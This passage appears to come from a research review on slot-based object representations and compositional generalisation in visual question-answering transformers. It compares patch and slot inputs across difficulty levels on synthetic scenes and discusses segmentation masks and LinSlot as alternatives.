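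The researchers reserved a fifth of all attribute combinations for the test. The training images contained 80 per cent of the combinations in the easy version, 40 per cent in the medium and 20 per cent in the hard. The table shows percentage accuracy on new combinations in textured scenes modelled on ClevrTex.

| Transformer | Input | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Patches | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
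| Small | Slots | 76.5 | 71.1 | 55.6 |
| Larger | Patches | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| Larger | Slots | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |

Slots clearly helped the small transformer, but the larger one did nearly as well without them. On MOVi-C, the small transformer scored 1.0 to 1.6 points higher with slots, while the larger one did about equally well with either input. Slots also helped when there were few training images. Grouping the patches into seven clusters with k-means worked much worse than slots on the textured scenes, so the benefit doesn't come only from a shorter input.

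Better object representations can't solve the whole problem, because even a transformer given the objects' true attributes struggled to reach 80 per cent on the hard version of the textured scenes. The study used only synthetic images, so it doesn't show whether slots would have the same advantage on photographs.

Kapl and colleagues compare slots with undivided patches, whereas Rubinstein and colleagues compare slots with masks from segmentation models. Dividing a scene into objects may therefore help even if slot attention is no longer the best way to do it. A direct test would be to give the question-answering transformers one vector for each segmented object.

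Masks would replace only the first step of symbol discovery, because a mask shows where an object is but not its colour or shape. SysBinder would be hard to adapt because it forms its slots and blocks together. However, Gandhi and colleagues point out that any slot method, including a pretrained one, could supply the slots for LinSlot. Someone could therefore try LinSlot on vectors from segmented objects and cluster the resulting blocks, though the attributes in photographs may not combine by addition.
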